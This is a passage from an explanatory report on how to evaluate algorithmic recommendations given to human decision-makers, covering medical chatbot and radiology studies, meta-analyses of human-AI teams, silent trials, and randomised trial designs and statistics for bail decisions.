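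Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a health website, so the experiment compares chatbots with what people already use rather than with people working unaided. This is the more practical comparison for a health service. The scoring may have made the models look better than they were. A response counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, which gave long lists an advantage, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

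Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores in the table describe models from 2024. A newer model might choose the right course of action more often, but these models already named a relevant condition over 90% of the time when they had the full text. More medical knowledge could therefore do little to close that gap, though a model that asked better questions might narrow it.

Testing with real people is expensive, so developers often use substitutes. Bean and colleagues tried two, starting with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. These scores had little relation to how well people did with the models. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

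### Results across many experiments

These two experiments fit a broader pattern. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They screened 5,126 papers and found 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Those papers contained 106 experiments, which produced 370 comparisons.

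*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve just by always following it.

The second result depended heavily on whether the people or the algorithm did better alone. The effects below are again given as Hedges' g, so 0.5 means half a standard deviation.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
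|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |

In tasks where people were stronger than the AI, combinations of the two did better, on average, than either alone. The bird-image experiment described earlier is an example. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, because there were only 34 such comparisons.

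The comparison is slightly biased against combinations because it uses the higher of two imperfectly measured scores. If a person and an algorithm are both truly 75% accurate, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the higher score will average almost 77%. A combination that was also 75% accurate would appear nearly two points worse. This bias makes small losses hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain a loss of half a standard deviation.

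A better model raises the algorithm-alone score and leaves the human-alone score unchanged, so the algorithm alone beats the human alone on more tasks, which is the kind of task where combinations have done worst. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which includes papers found up to October, reports a shortfall of −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one (−0.39 to −0.07), so we can't conclude that the shortfall has grown, but newer systems have not eliminated it. The update accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

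### Why combinations fall short

Over-reliance means following an algorithm's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Telling people to trust the algorithm more may reduce under-reliance, but it will also increase over-reliance unless they can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

Improving on an algorithm's decisions by overriding some of them gets harder as the algorithm becomes more accurate. Suppose a decision has two options and a person overrides 10% of recommendations with no idea which are wrong. If the algorithm is right 73% of the time, the overrides fix 2.7 errors in every 100 cases and create 7.3, so accuracy falls by 4.6 points to 68.4%. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, they fix 0.5 errors and create 9.5, so accuracy falls by 9 points, about twice as much, to 86%.

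The radiologists both over-relied and under-relied. To see how, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. They described the change with an equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before seeing the AI)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they don't. The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, b and d should both be 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own opinion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar tendency to underweight AI advice.

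Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI's prediction is four times as common among patients who have it as among those who don't. If the prediction reflects evidence the radiologist hasn't considered, the probability should rise to 50%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to about 30%, which is under-reliance. But the prediction may be based on the same shadow the radiologist has already considered. In that case it adds nothing, the probability should stay at 20%, and a radiologist who raises it to 30% has counted the shadow twice.

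The second mistake explains why the AI sometimes made radiologists' readings worse. When it gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Their readings got worse when the AI's predictions were uncertain and better when it predicted with confidence that a condition was absent. These effects cancelled out, so the readings did not change in quality on average.

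Chatbot users had a different problem. Information was lost both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and 16 began with a message that left out important details. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also reacted to small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

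Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them relevant. In users' final lists, 39% of the conditions were relevant, which is only slightly higher, so users were not very good at picking out the right suggestions.

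One remedy, showing people the reasons for a recommendation, made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and suggests a reason. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions were right, so they could not learn when to trust the AI. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when participants got both explanations and feedback, but worse than the better of the two when they got explanations without feedback. The studies differed in many other ways, so experiments are still needed to establish whether feedback helps.

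Another remedy is to divide the cases. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to calculate whether to assign it to the AI, a radiologist or a radiologist with the AI. For one common finding, if missing a diagnosis is very harmful, a radiologist should be involved in about half of the cases, usually without the AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance, too few to judge whether doing so helps. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work, though those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

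### Do the results apply to real decisions?

Participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer if they are careless. To encourage effort, radiologists in the lung cancer study were told that a senior colleague would compare their performance, but nobody did. To test whether lack of effort was a problem, Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy. The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy. They also compared participants with the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. Both groups disagreed with the expert panel about 19% of the time. So low stakes probably don't explain why the AI failed to help these radiologists.

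The objection is stronger for the chatbot study. Its participants were not ill, and fear might make a real patient more or less careful. A real patient could also answer questions that the written scenario did not cover. In the 2026 update, online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate how much AI can help professionals.

Some experiments also include more wrong advice than people would normally see. In the mammogram experiment described at the beginning, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. That is a good way to study over-reliance, but the overall score would be misleading for a product that is wrong 5% of the time. Researchers can report results separately for right and wrong advice and then weight them by the product's real error rate. The weighted score may still be misleading, because people who rarely see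 errors may stop looking for them.

The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have studied arrangements unlike those in actual use. Their meta-analysis also included only studies that scored people and AI separately, so it leaves out tasks that neither can do alone, where combining them might be most valuable.

Most experiments are also too short to show whether people change how they treat an algorithm as they keep using it at work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, so the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually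 right, or they may have stopped checking.

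## Designing a trial of recommendations on live cases

A hospital that starts using a prediction model can keep checking whether the model's predictions come true. Regulators' guidance on medical AI mostly recommends this kind of monitoring. This monitoring can miss serious harm, because doctors who act on a prediction change the outcome the hospital later compares it with.

### When predictions come true and patients do worse

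*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre wants to give it only to patients who will live long enough to justify it. Researchers use past records to train a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has stopped treating the patients it was helping.

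Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| **Survivors with slow-growing tumours** | 60 | 60 |
| **Survivors with fast-growing tumours** | 40 | 20 |
| **Model's AUROC** | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model appears to improve because the new policy has widened the gap in survival between the two groups, which raises the model's AUROC.

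Monitoring can also make a useful model look bad. Suppose a model identifies people with a 40% risk of a heart attack, and doctors start giving them a treatment that cuts the risk to 20%, the same as everyone else's. The model's AUROC falls to 0.5, no better than guessing, so a hospital that judged the model by accuracy would withdraw it.

Checking calibration helps a little. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays well calibrated after doctors start acting on it, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to outcomes. Their proof covers a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature.

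In the radiotherapy example, the cancer centre would notice that only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived, when the model had predicted 40%. But it couldn't tell from this before-and-after comparison whether the new policy caused the shortfall, because patients might have been sicker that year. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients with other caregivers' patients over the same period.

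### Running the algorithm silently first

Before a trial, an organisation can test the algorithm by silent running, computing and storing recommendations on live cases without showing them to the decision-makers. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for doing this in pathology, specifies a frozen system, one that nobody retrains or adjusts during the test.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why this step is worthwhile. The researchers' model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. It had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out images from the original data. When they ran it silently on 523 kidneys from new clinic visits, the AUROC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

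The new patients were younger and had more obstructions on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUROC to 0.85. Because Kwong and colleagues had used these cases to find the fault, they retrained the model and tested it silently on another 711 kidneys, where it reached 0.91. The doctors treating these children never saw a prediction, so the fault did not affect anyone's care.

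Silent running also shows how many alerts a tool would produce and how often its recommendations would differ from people's decisions. If a court's judges already agree with the algorithm in 97% of cases, showing them its recommendations is unlikely to improve many decisions.

But people still make the decisions, so the selective labels problem remains. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so their model's score partly measures how well the model predicts whether surgeons will operate.

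Even complete outcome data do not show whether acting on a prediction would help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while officials kept allocating rental assistance as usual. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The existing process targeted few of the people on the list, so this is mostly evidence of what happens without help. It does not show whether rental assistance would have kept those 22 people housed, a question the researchers plan to address next with a randomised trial.

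Published silent tests vary a lot. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such tests from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all the tests reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the algorithm's output against what clinicians found on site.

### What to settle before the first case

A trial of recommendations needs at least two groups of cases, called arms. Decision-makers see the algorithm's recommendations in one arm but not in the other. The algorithm should still generate and store recommendations in the second arm, so that researchers have one for every case.

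Suppose judges who see the algorithm's recommendations agree with them in 80% of cases. Seeing the recommendations has changed little if judges who don't see them make the recommended decision in 78% of cases, but a lot if the figure is 60%. Researchers can't tell which is true unless they store the recommendations they hide from judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues also need these hidden recommendations to evaluate decisions made by the algorithm alone.

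*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks the patient's record and shows a red alert for serious concerns. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. These clinicians may have learned to avoid the mistakes that cause alerts, or their patients may have become easier to treat. Penda also logged the alerts that clinicians without the tool would have received, which makes it possible to check whether easier cases explain the fall.

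The person affected by the decision should not know which arm the case is in. Researchers call this single-blinding, because the decision-maker inevitably knows. It supports the assumption that a recommendation can affect the outcome only by changing the decision. An arrestee who learns that an algorithm has predicted a missed court date might make more effort to turn up. The same signature bond would then lead to different outcomes in the two arms, and the arrestee would no longer have a single value of Y(0). Single-blinding may be difficult where defendants are entitled to see everything the judge relied on.

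Researchers also need to choose the main outcome before they see any results. In the Nairobi study, physicians who reviewed the visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But 3.8% of those clinicians' patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. That difference could be due to chance. Someone who chose the outcome afterwards could present the tool as a clear success or as unproven. The tool prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may come from better notes rather than better decisions.

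Both arms need the same length of follow-up. In Dane County, researchers recorded missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes for two years after randomisation. Researchers should also state in the trial plan whether they will include the first few weeks in the main analysis. In Nairobi, the tool's effect was larger after an initial period in which Penda was still adjusting it and encouraging clinicians to use it. A court that expects a similar settling-in period can exclude it if it decides to do so in advance.

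Medical trials of algorithms have two sets of guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for reports of results. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, they call for a description of the algorithm, the information it needs, how people will use it, and how the researchers will handle errors and updates.

### Randomising cases, decision-makers or sites

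Researchers can randomly choose which cases include a recommendation, which people receive recommendations, or which courts or hospitals use the algorithm.

| What chance determines | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Which cases come with a recommendation** | Compares each person's decisions with and without it | What people learn from some cases can affect how they decide others |
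| **Which people receive recommendations** | Nobody switches between seeing and not seeing them | People differ, so the trial needs many of them |
| **Which sites use the algorithm** | Colleagues at the same site all work the same way | There are usually few sites, and they differ too |

Dane County randomised cases. A court official calculated a risk score for every arrestee but gave it to the judge only in even-numbered cases. Randomising by case worked with a single judge, and differences between judges couldn't distort the comparison. But anyone who assigns case numbers can predict which arm a case will be in, so a random list that court staff can't see would be safer.

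A judge who sees the scores for half of the cases may also learn from them. If the judge learns to pay more attention to previous missed court dates, decisions may also improve in the odd-numbered cases, where no score is shown. The difference between the arms would then understate the benefit of the tool.

Giving all the recommendations to some judges and none to others avoids this, but the judges may still influence each other. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) gives the example of a tool that encourages doctors to send patients to intensive care. If the doctors who use it fill the beds, their colleagues' patients may not get one. Doctors may also tell each other whether the tool is any good. When such effects are likely, randomising whole hospitals is better, though it usually makes the results less precise.

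Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions in papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Of these, 189 trials randomised decision-makers, 52 randomised individual decisions and 11 randomised groups of decision-makers. In most of the others, people did the same task first without the algorithm and then with it. Only 68 trials took place in real working conditions. An AI tool did the search and screening, and one researcher checked the extracted data and made many corrections, so the counts may contain some errors.

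### Why a partial rollout may give the wrong answer

Hiding the recommendation in half of the cases can also change how a judge treats the other half. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe this in terms of responsiveness, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that differs from what the judge would have decided alone. They propose three models of how responsiveness might change during a trial:

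- **Exposure:** Judges become more responsive as they see recommendations in a larger share of their cases, because they like to decide consistently.
- **Limited capacity:** Judges become less responsive as they see more high-risk predictions, because they can act on only so many.
- **Low trust:** Judges become less responsive as they see more wrong predictions.

Suppose a judge follows the algorithm only if recommendations have appeared in more than 60% of cases so far. A court shows the recommendation in every second case, starting with the second, so the share never goes above 50%. In a trial of 1,000 cases, the judge sees 500 recommendations. About 100 of them differ from what the judge would have decided, but the judge ignores them all, so the trial finds no effect. If the court had shown a recommendation in all 1,000 cases, the judge would have changed about 200 decisions.

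Randomising judges would solve this problem. If one such judge saw the recommendation in all 500 of their cases and another saw it in none of the other 500, the first would change about 100 decisions and the trial would detect the effect.

Responsiveness may also change gradually. In the exposure model, it could be

responsiveness = b + a × share of cases with a recommendation

where b is the judge's initial responsiveness and a is how much it rises with full exposure. In the other two models, responsiveness falls instead, in proportion to the share of cases with a high-risk prediction or a visibly wrong one.

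The table uses invented numbers to compare full adoption with a trial that shows half of the recommendations. In each row, following every recommendation would increase the use of cash bail by 10 percentage points. In the exposure model, b is 0.2 and a is 0.6. In the other models, responsiveness starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.4 times the relevant share. Half of the predictions are high-risk and a quarter are wrong.

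| Model | Responsiveness in the trial | Responsiveness after full adoption | Increase in cash bail in the trial | Increase in cash bail after full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | 50% | 80% | 5 points | 8 points |
| **Limited capacity** | 40% | 30% | 4 points | 3 points |
| **Low trust** | 45% | 40% | 4.5 points | 4 points |

The trial underestimates the effect on decisions in the first model and overestimates it in the other two. This doesn't show whether the decisions get better or worse. The low-trust model is a poor fit for bail, because a judge usually decides many other cases before learning whether a prediction was right. It fits hospital alerts better, since a doctor may soon learn whether a patient had the predicted infection.

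In Dane County, Imai and colleagues tested whether recommendations in earlier cases influenced later decisions and found no significant evidence that they did. Raji and Liu argue that the test couldn't have detected the problem they describe, because it changed the order in which recommendations appeared but not the share of cases that had one. If the judge was reacting to that share, which stayed close to half, the order would make little difference. To detect such a reaction, researchers would have to vary the share, for example by showing one group of judges a recommendation in a quarter of their cases and another group in three-quarters.

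Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate sending the cases to several judges who behaved as the exposure model predicts. The estimated effect on decisions for non-white women changed by as much as a factor of ten depending on how Raji and Liu distributed the recommendations, while the estimate for white men hardly changed. The simulation shows how much the design could matter, but it doesn't show that the real judge behaved as the model predicts.

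### First use and long use

Even if judges see a recommendation in every case, its effect may change as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi isolate this change by comparing people who have had different amounts of exposure to the algorithm. Suppose a trial has the following results in its twentieth week.

| Judge's experience of the recommendations | Right decisions in week 20 |
|---|---|
| Has never seen them | 70% |
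| Sees them for the first time in week 20 | 76% |
| Has seen them every week | 73% |
| Saw them every week until now, but not in week 20 | 66% |

They define four effects:

- The **global effect** compares always having the recommendations with never having them. Here it is 73 − 70 = +3 points.
- The **immediate effect** compares seeing them for the first time with never having seen them. Here it is 76 − 70 = +6 points.
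- The **habituation effect** compares long use with first use. Here it is 73 − 76 = −3 points.
- The **skilling effect** compares people who have just lost the recommendations with people who never had them. Here it is 66 − 70 = −4 points, which suggests that the judges have lost some of their own skill.

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the result for first use cancels out:

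always − never = (first use − never) + (always − first use)

In the example, 3 = 6 − 3. The skilling effect is not part of this sum.

A court that knew only the global effect would not know how to improve the tool. A gain of 3 points could consist of an immediate effect of −2 and a habituation effect of +5. Judges would then make worse decisions at first but learn to use the recommendations well, so the court should train them before they use the tool on real cases. If the effects were +6 and −3, the benefit would be fading, and further training or fewer recommendations might help. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the judges as well, because a fading benefit could mean that they have started to follow bad advice or ignore good advice.

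Separating the effects also helps explain changes over time. If the global effect falls from 6 points in the first week to 3 points in the twentieth, the cause may be habituation, but the algorithm may also have become less useful to everyone, including new users, because the mix of cases has changed or judges have become more experienced. Measuring the immediate effect in week 20 shows whether the algorithm has become less useful in this way.

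### Staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects, a trial needs people with each kind of experience at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call a stepped double wedge. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial introduces a tool to different people or sites at different times. The double version also takes it away from some people at different times, and includes people who always have it and people who never do. Over four periods, the schedule looks like this:

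| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| **Never** | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| **Start in 2** | Hidden | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| **Start in 3** | Hidden | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| **Start in 4** | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| **Stop in 2** | Shown | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| **Stop in 3** | Shown | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
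| **Stop in 4** | Shown | Shown | Shown | Hidden |

In period 3, the "never" and "start in 4" groups have never seen a recommendation, while the "always" and "stop in 4" groups have always seen them. The "start in 3" group is seeing them for the first time, and the "stop in 3" group has just stopped seeing them. Comparing these four sets of people gives the four effects.

The disadvantage is a less precise estimate of the global effect. If the eight groups are the same size, only half of the judges contribute to that estimate in period 3, and only a quarter do in period 4. A simpler trial that gave half of the judges the recommendations throughout would use all the judges in every period. Wang and Baiocchi provide a formula for choosing group sizes that minimizes the worst-case error, but the share of judges contributing to the estimate still falls as the trial goes on.

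Randomising cases gives more precise estimates, but they may be biased. Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and people who see its recommendation in every case eventually become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. If they see it in only half of their cases, the increase is 10 points. Per 100 cases, the other 10 points would have produced eight more right decisions and two more wrong ones, so the trial underestimates the long-run benefit of full adoption by 6 percentage points.

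Whether avoiding this bias is worth the loss of precision depends on the number of decision-makers. The table shows roughly how many decision-makers a trial needed, in Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, before the double wedge estimated the average global effect more accurately than randomising cases did. The columns show the most that past exposure could change a decision-maker's chance of following a recommendation.

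| How people change with use | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow all recommendations more** | 3,678 | 833 | 175 |
| **Learn which recommendations to follow** | 1,247 | 260 | Better at every size tested |
| **Follow fewer after seeing errors** | Worse at every size tested | Worse at every size tested | 5,827 |

The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. In a trial of that size, the double wedge would give a better estimate of the global effect only if people quickly learned which recommendations to trust. Researchers running a small trial may do better to randomise decision-makers and measure only the global effect. They might still choose the double wedge to measure the other three effects, because there is no straightforward way to estimate those when cases are randomised individually.

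Only 51 of the 274 trials (19%) addressed whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access, although every trial had people who used the algorithm more than once.

### Letting the algorithm decide alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues mention that a trial could have a third arm, in which the organisation carries out the algorithm's recommendation automatically. In a bail trial, that arm would release some people whom a judge would have detained, so researchers would find out whether those people reoffended. Without that arm, they can usually calculate only a range for how well the algorithm would do alone.

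Whether such an arm is legal depends on the decision. Lenders already approve many loans automatically, so a trial might require little change. Criminal courts have much less freedom. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but not to let the scores determine whether someone goes to prison. That ruling suggests how a court might view a trial in which a formula alone sets conditions for release, although it did not concern bail. In the European Union, data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An ethics committee can't waive these laws for a trial.

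Even a silent test may need approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the United States, an ethics board typically gives the silent stage a faster review but must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

An algorithm-alone arm has to be fair to the people in it as well as legal. Medical researchers usually require equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which arm is better. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that this is already difficult when a trial withholds predictions that doctors could have acted on. Withholding them is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether they improve care. An algorithm-alone arm withholds a person's judgement instead, so researchers need good evidence beforehand that the algorithm might do at least as well. Silent running and tests on known cases can provide some of that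 evidence, but they may miss dangers that only a person would notice, such as a threat to a witness.

Consent is easier to obtain in medicine than in criminal justice. A patient can agree to let software read a scan and can ask for a doctor's opinion afterwards. An arrestee who might otherwise spend the night in jail is hardly free to refuse, and the possible victims of a mistaken release have no say.

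Letting a human block dangerous decisions would make the algorithm's arm safer but would also change what the trial tests. If a judge blocks 5% of the releases, the results describe the algorithm with that safeguard. Researchers should record every intervention and keep those cases in their randomly assigned arm. Otherwise the results would omit some of the algorithm's worst recommendations.

A court could also automate only the lenient recommendations, granting a signature bond whenever the algorithm recommended one and sending all other cases to a judge. Nobody would have to pay cash bail because of the algorithm alone, but some people released automatically, whom a judge would have held, might commit crimes. The trial would measure how well this arrangement works, but not how the algorithm would do if it decided every case.

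## Calculating from a trial whether the recommendations helped

In a trial that shows judges the recommendation in some cases and hides it in others, judges decide either with the algorithm or alone, but the algorithm never decides alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out what such a trial can establish about all three ways of deciding.

### What the method assumes

Cases must be randomly assigned to come with a recommendation or not, and every kind of case must have some chance of being assigned to either arm. The recommendation must also affect outcomes only by changing the judge's decision, so arrestees shouldn't know which arm they are in. A well-run trial meets these conditions by design.

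The method assumes nothing about how judges decide. The comparison between the arms is still fair if a judge reacts to a threat that isn't in the case file, or detains everybody accused of a certain crime. Both cause problems for estimates from past records, because those estimates use released people to stand in for similar people who were detained. A trial compares one whole arm with the other, and random assignment makes the two similar even in ways that nobody recorded.

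The method assumes that showing a recommendation in one case leaves decisions in other cases unchanged. To make this assumption more credible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests from the Dane County data, so that one arrestee's hearings could not affect each other. A judge who sees many recommendations could still change habits, and Wang and Baiocchi point out that the method does not address such changes.

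### Counting false positives that nobody can see

Suppose a court randomises 2,000 cases. The 1,000 without a recommendation turn out exactly like the 1,000 past decisions in the earlier example, and the other 1,000 look like this:

| | Released, reoffended | Released, did not reoffend | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden, algorithm recommends release** | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| **Hidden, algorithm recommends detention** | 50 | 50 | 150 |
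| **Shown, algorithm recommends release** | 110 | 540 | 100 |
| **Shown, algorithm recommends detention** | 30 | 40 | 180 |

The false negatives can be counted from the trial's records. In cases where judges couldn't see the recommendation, they released 150 people who reoffended, compared with 140 in cases where they could see it, so the false negative proportion fell by 0.01.

The false positives are people the judges detained who would not have reoffended, and nobody can count those. But everyone who would not reoffend if released, meaning everyone with Y(0) = 0, is either a true negative (released) or a false positive (detained). Showing a judge a recommendation can't change what an arrestee would do after release, and chance decided who went into which arm. The share of people with Y(0) = 0 is therefore the same in both arms, apart from luck:

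true negatives (shown) + false positives (shown) = true negatives (hidden) + false positives (hidden)

Rearranging gives the main result:

change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

True negatives rose from 550 to 580. If judges released 30 more of the people who would not reoffend, they must have detained 30 fewer of them, so the false positive proportion fell by 0.03. The change in classification risk is

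change in false negatives − l × change in true negatives = −0.01 − 0.03l

which is −0.04 when the two errors count equally (l = 1).

The court learns that there were 30 fewer false positives with the recommendation, but not how many there were in either arm. If 600 people in each arm would not reoffend, the judges detained 50 of them without the recommendation and 20 with it. If 800 would not reoffend, the judges detained 250 without it and 220 with it.

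The table also shows where the improvement came from. With the recommendations visible, judges released 50 more of the people the algorithm would release, and 40 of those extra releases were right. They released 30 fewer of the people it would detain, and 20 of those extra detentions were right. In total, 60 decisions were better and 20 were worse, so there were 40 fewer errors. These are net figures, so the judges may also have changed some decisions in the opposite direction.

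The same reasoning covers people who think that even a justified detention does some harm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can still calculate the exact difference in risk when correct decisions are counted as harmful too. If each justified detention counts as a fifth as harmful as a new crime, the 10 extra ones in this example add 0.002 to the change in risk, which becomes −0.038.

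Error rates are harder to calculate. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people who would reoffend. Nobody knows that second number, so the court can't calculate the rate itself. But the number is the same in both arms, so the rate must have fallen by the same proportion as the count of false negatives, which fell 7%, from 150 to 140.

### How many cases a trial needs

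To measure the uncertainty, researchers can give every case a single score, W:

- 1 if the judge released the person and the person reoffended
- −l if the judge released the person and the person did not reoffend
- 0 if the judge detained the person

Koch and Imai prove that this standard loss ranks policies in the same order as classification risk. The difference between the two arms' averages of W equals the difference in risk, although the average itself is not the risk. With l = 1, the average is (150 − 550) ÷ 1,000 = −0.40 without the recommendation and (140 − 580) ÷ 1,000 = −0.44 with it.

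The variance of W is 0.540 in the first arm and 0.526 in the second, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.540 ÷ 1,000 + 0.526 ÷ 1,000) = 0.033

The 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.02. The recommendations might have prevented as many as 100 errors per 1,000 cases or caused as many as 20, so the court couldn't conclude that they helped.

A trial this size would usually miss an improvement of 0.04. It would find a statistically significant effect less than a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance, the court would need

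(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.540 + 0.526) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 5,200 cases per arm

or about 10,400 in all. Halving the improvement would quadruple the number.

Ben-Michael and colleagues did a similar calculation using the variability in their Dane County data. The table gives the chance of detecting a true difference in risk.

| Cases in both arms together | Difference of 0.01 | Difference of 0.05 | Difference of 0.10 |
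|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 4% | 17% | 53% |
| **2,000** | 5% | 30% | 82% |
| **5,000** | 7% | 62% | 99% |

A trial with 2,000 cases can therefore rule out a very large benefit, but finding no significant effect says little about a modest one.

These figures are for trials that randomise individual cases. A court that randomises judges instead needs more cases, because one judge's cases tend to resemble each other and so each provides less information. With 100 cases per judge and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the trial would need about twice as many cases.

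### Adjusting for chance differences between the arms

In the example, the algorithm recommends release for exactly 750 people in each arm. A real trial might have 770 in one and 730 in the other, and the arm with more low-risk people would look a little better by chance. Comparing the averages of W is still valid, because the standard error accounts for such chance differences, but researchers can reduce the uncertainty by taking the information in the files into account.

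Ben-Michael and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which combines predictions with weighting as before. One model predicts the chance that a judge releases someone with a given file, r, and another predicts the chance that such a person reoffends if released, q. Researchers estimate both separately for decisions with and without the recommendation. The predicted score is

predicted W = r × [q − l × (1 − q)]

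For cases that were in the arm in question, the estimator then adds a correction:

(actual W − predicted W) ÷ probability of being in that arm

Suppose judges would release a person 80% of the time with the recommendation and 70% without it, and the person has a 20% chance of reoffending either way. With l = 1, the predicted scores are −0.48 and −0.42. Suppose also that the case was in the arm with the recommendation, the judge released the person, and no crime followed, so the actual W is −1. The score with the recommendation becomes −0.48 + (−0.52 ÷ 0.5) = −1.52, and the score without it stays at −0.42. The difference between them, −1.10, is this case's contribution to the average. The average over all cases estimates the change in risk.

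In the earlier work with past records, the weights depended on the probability that a judge would release someone, which analysts had to estimate and could get badly wrong. In the trial, they depend on the probability that the judge saw the recommendation, which the researchers set. Poor models of decisions and reoffending therefore don't bias the result if the trial is large, though better models make it more precise. If the files explain a fifth of the variation in W, the court needs about 4,200 cases per arm instead of 5,200.

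### Limits on how the algorithm would do alone

In the earlier analysis of past decisions, the only unknown outcomes that mattered belonged to the 150 people whom the judges detained and the algorithm would release. If u of them would reoffend, the difference in risk at l = 1 is

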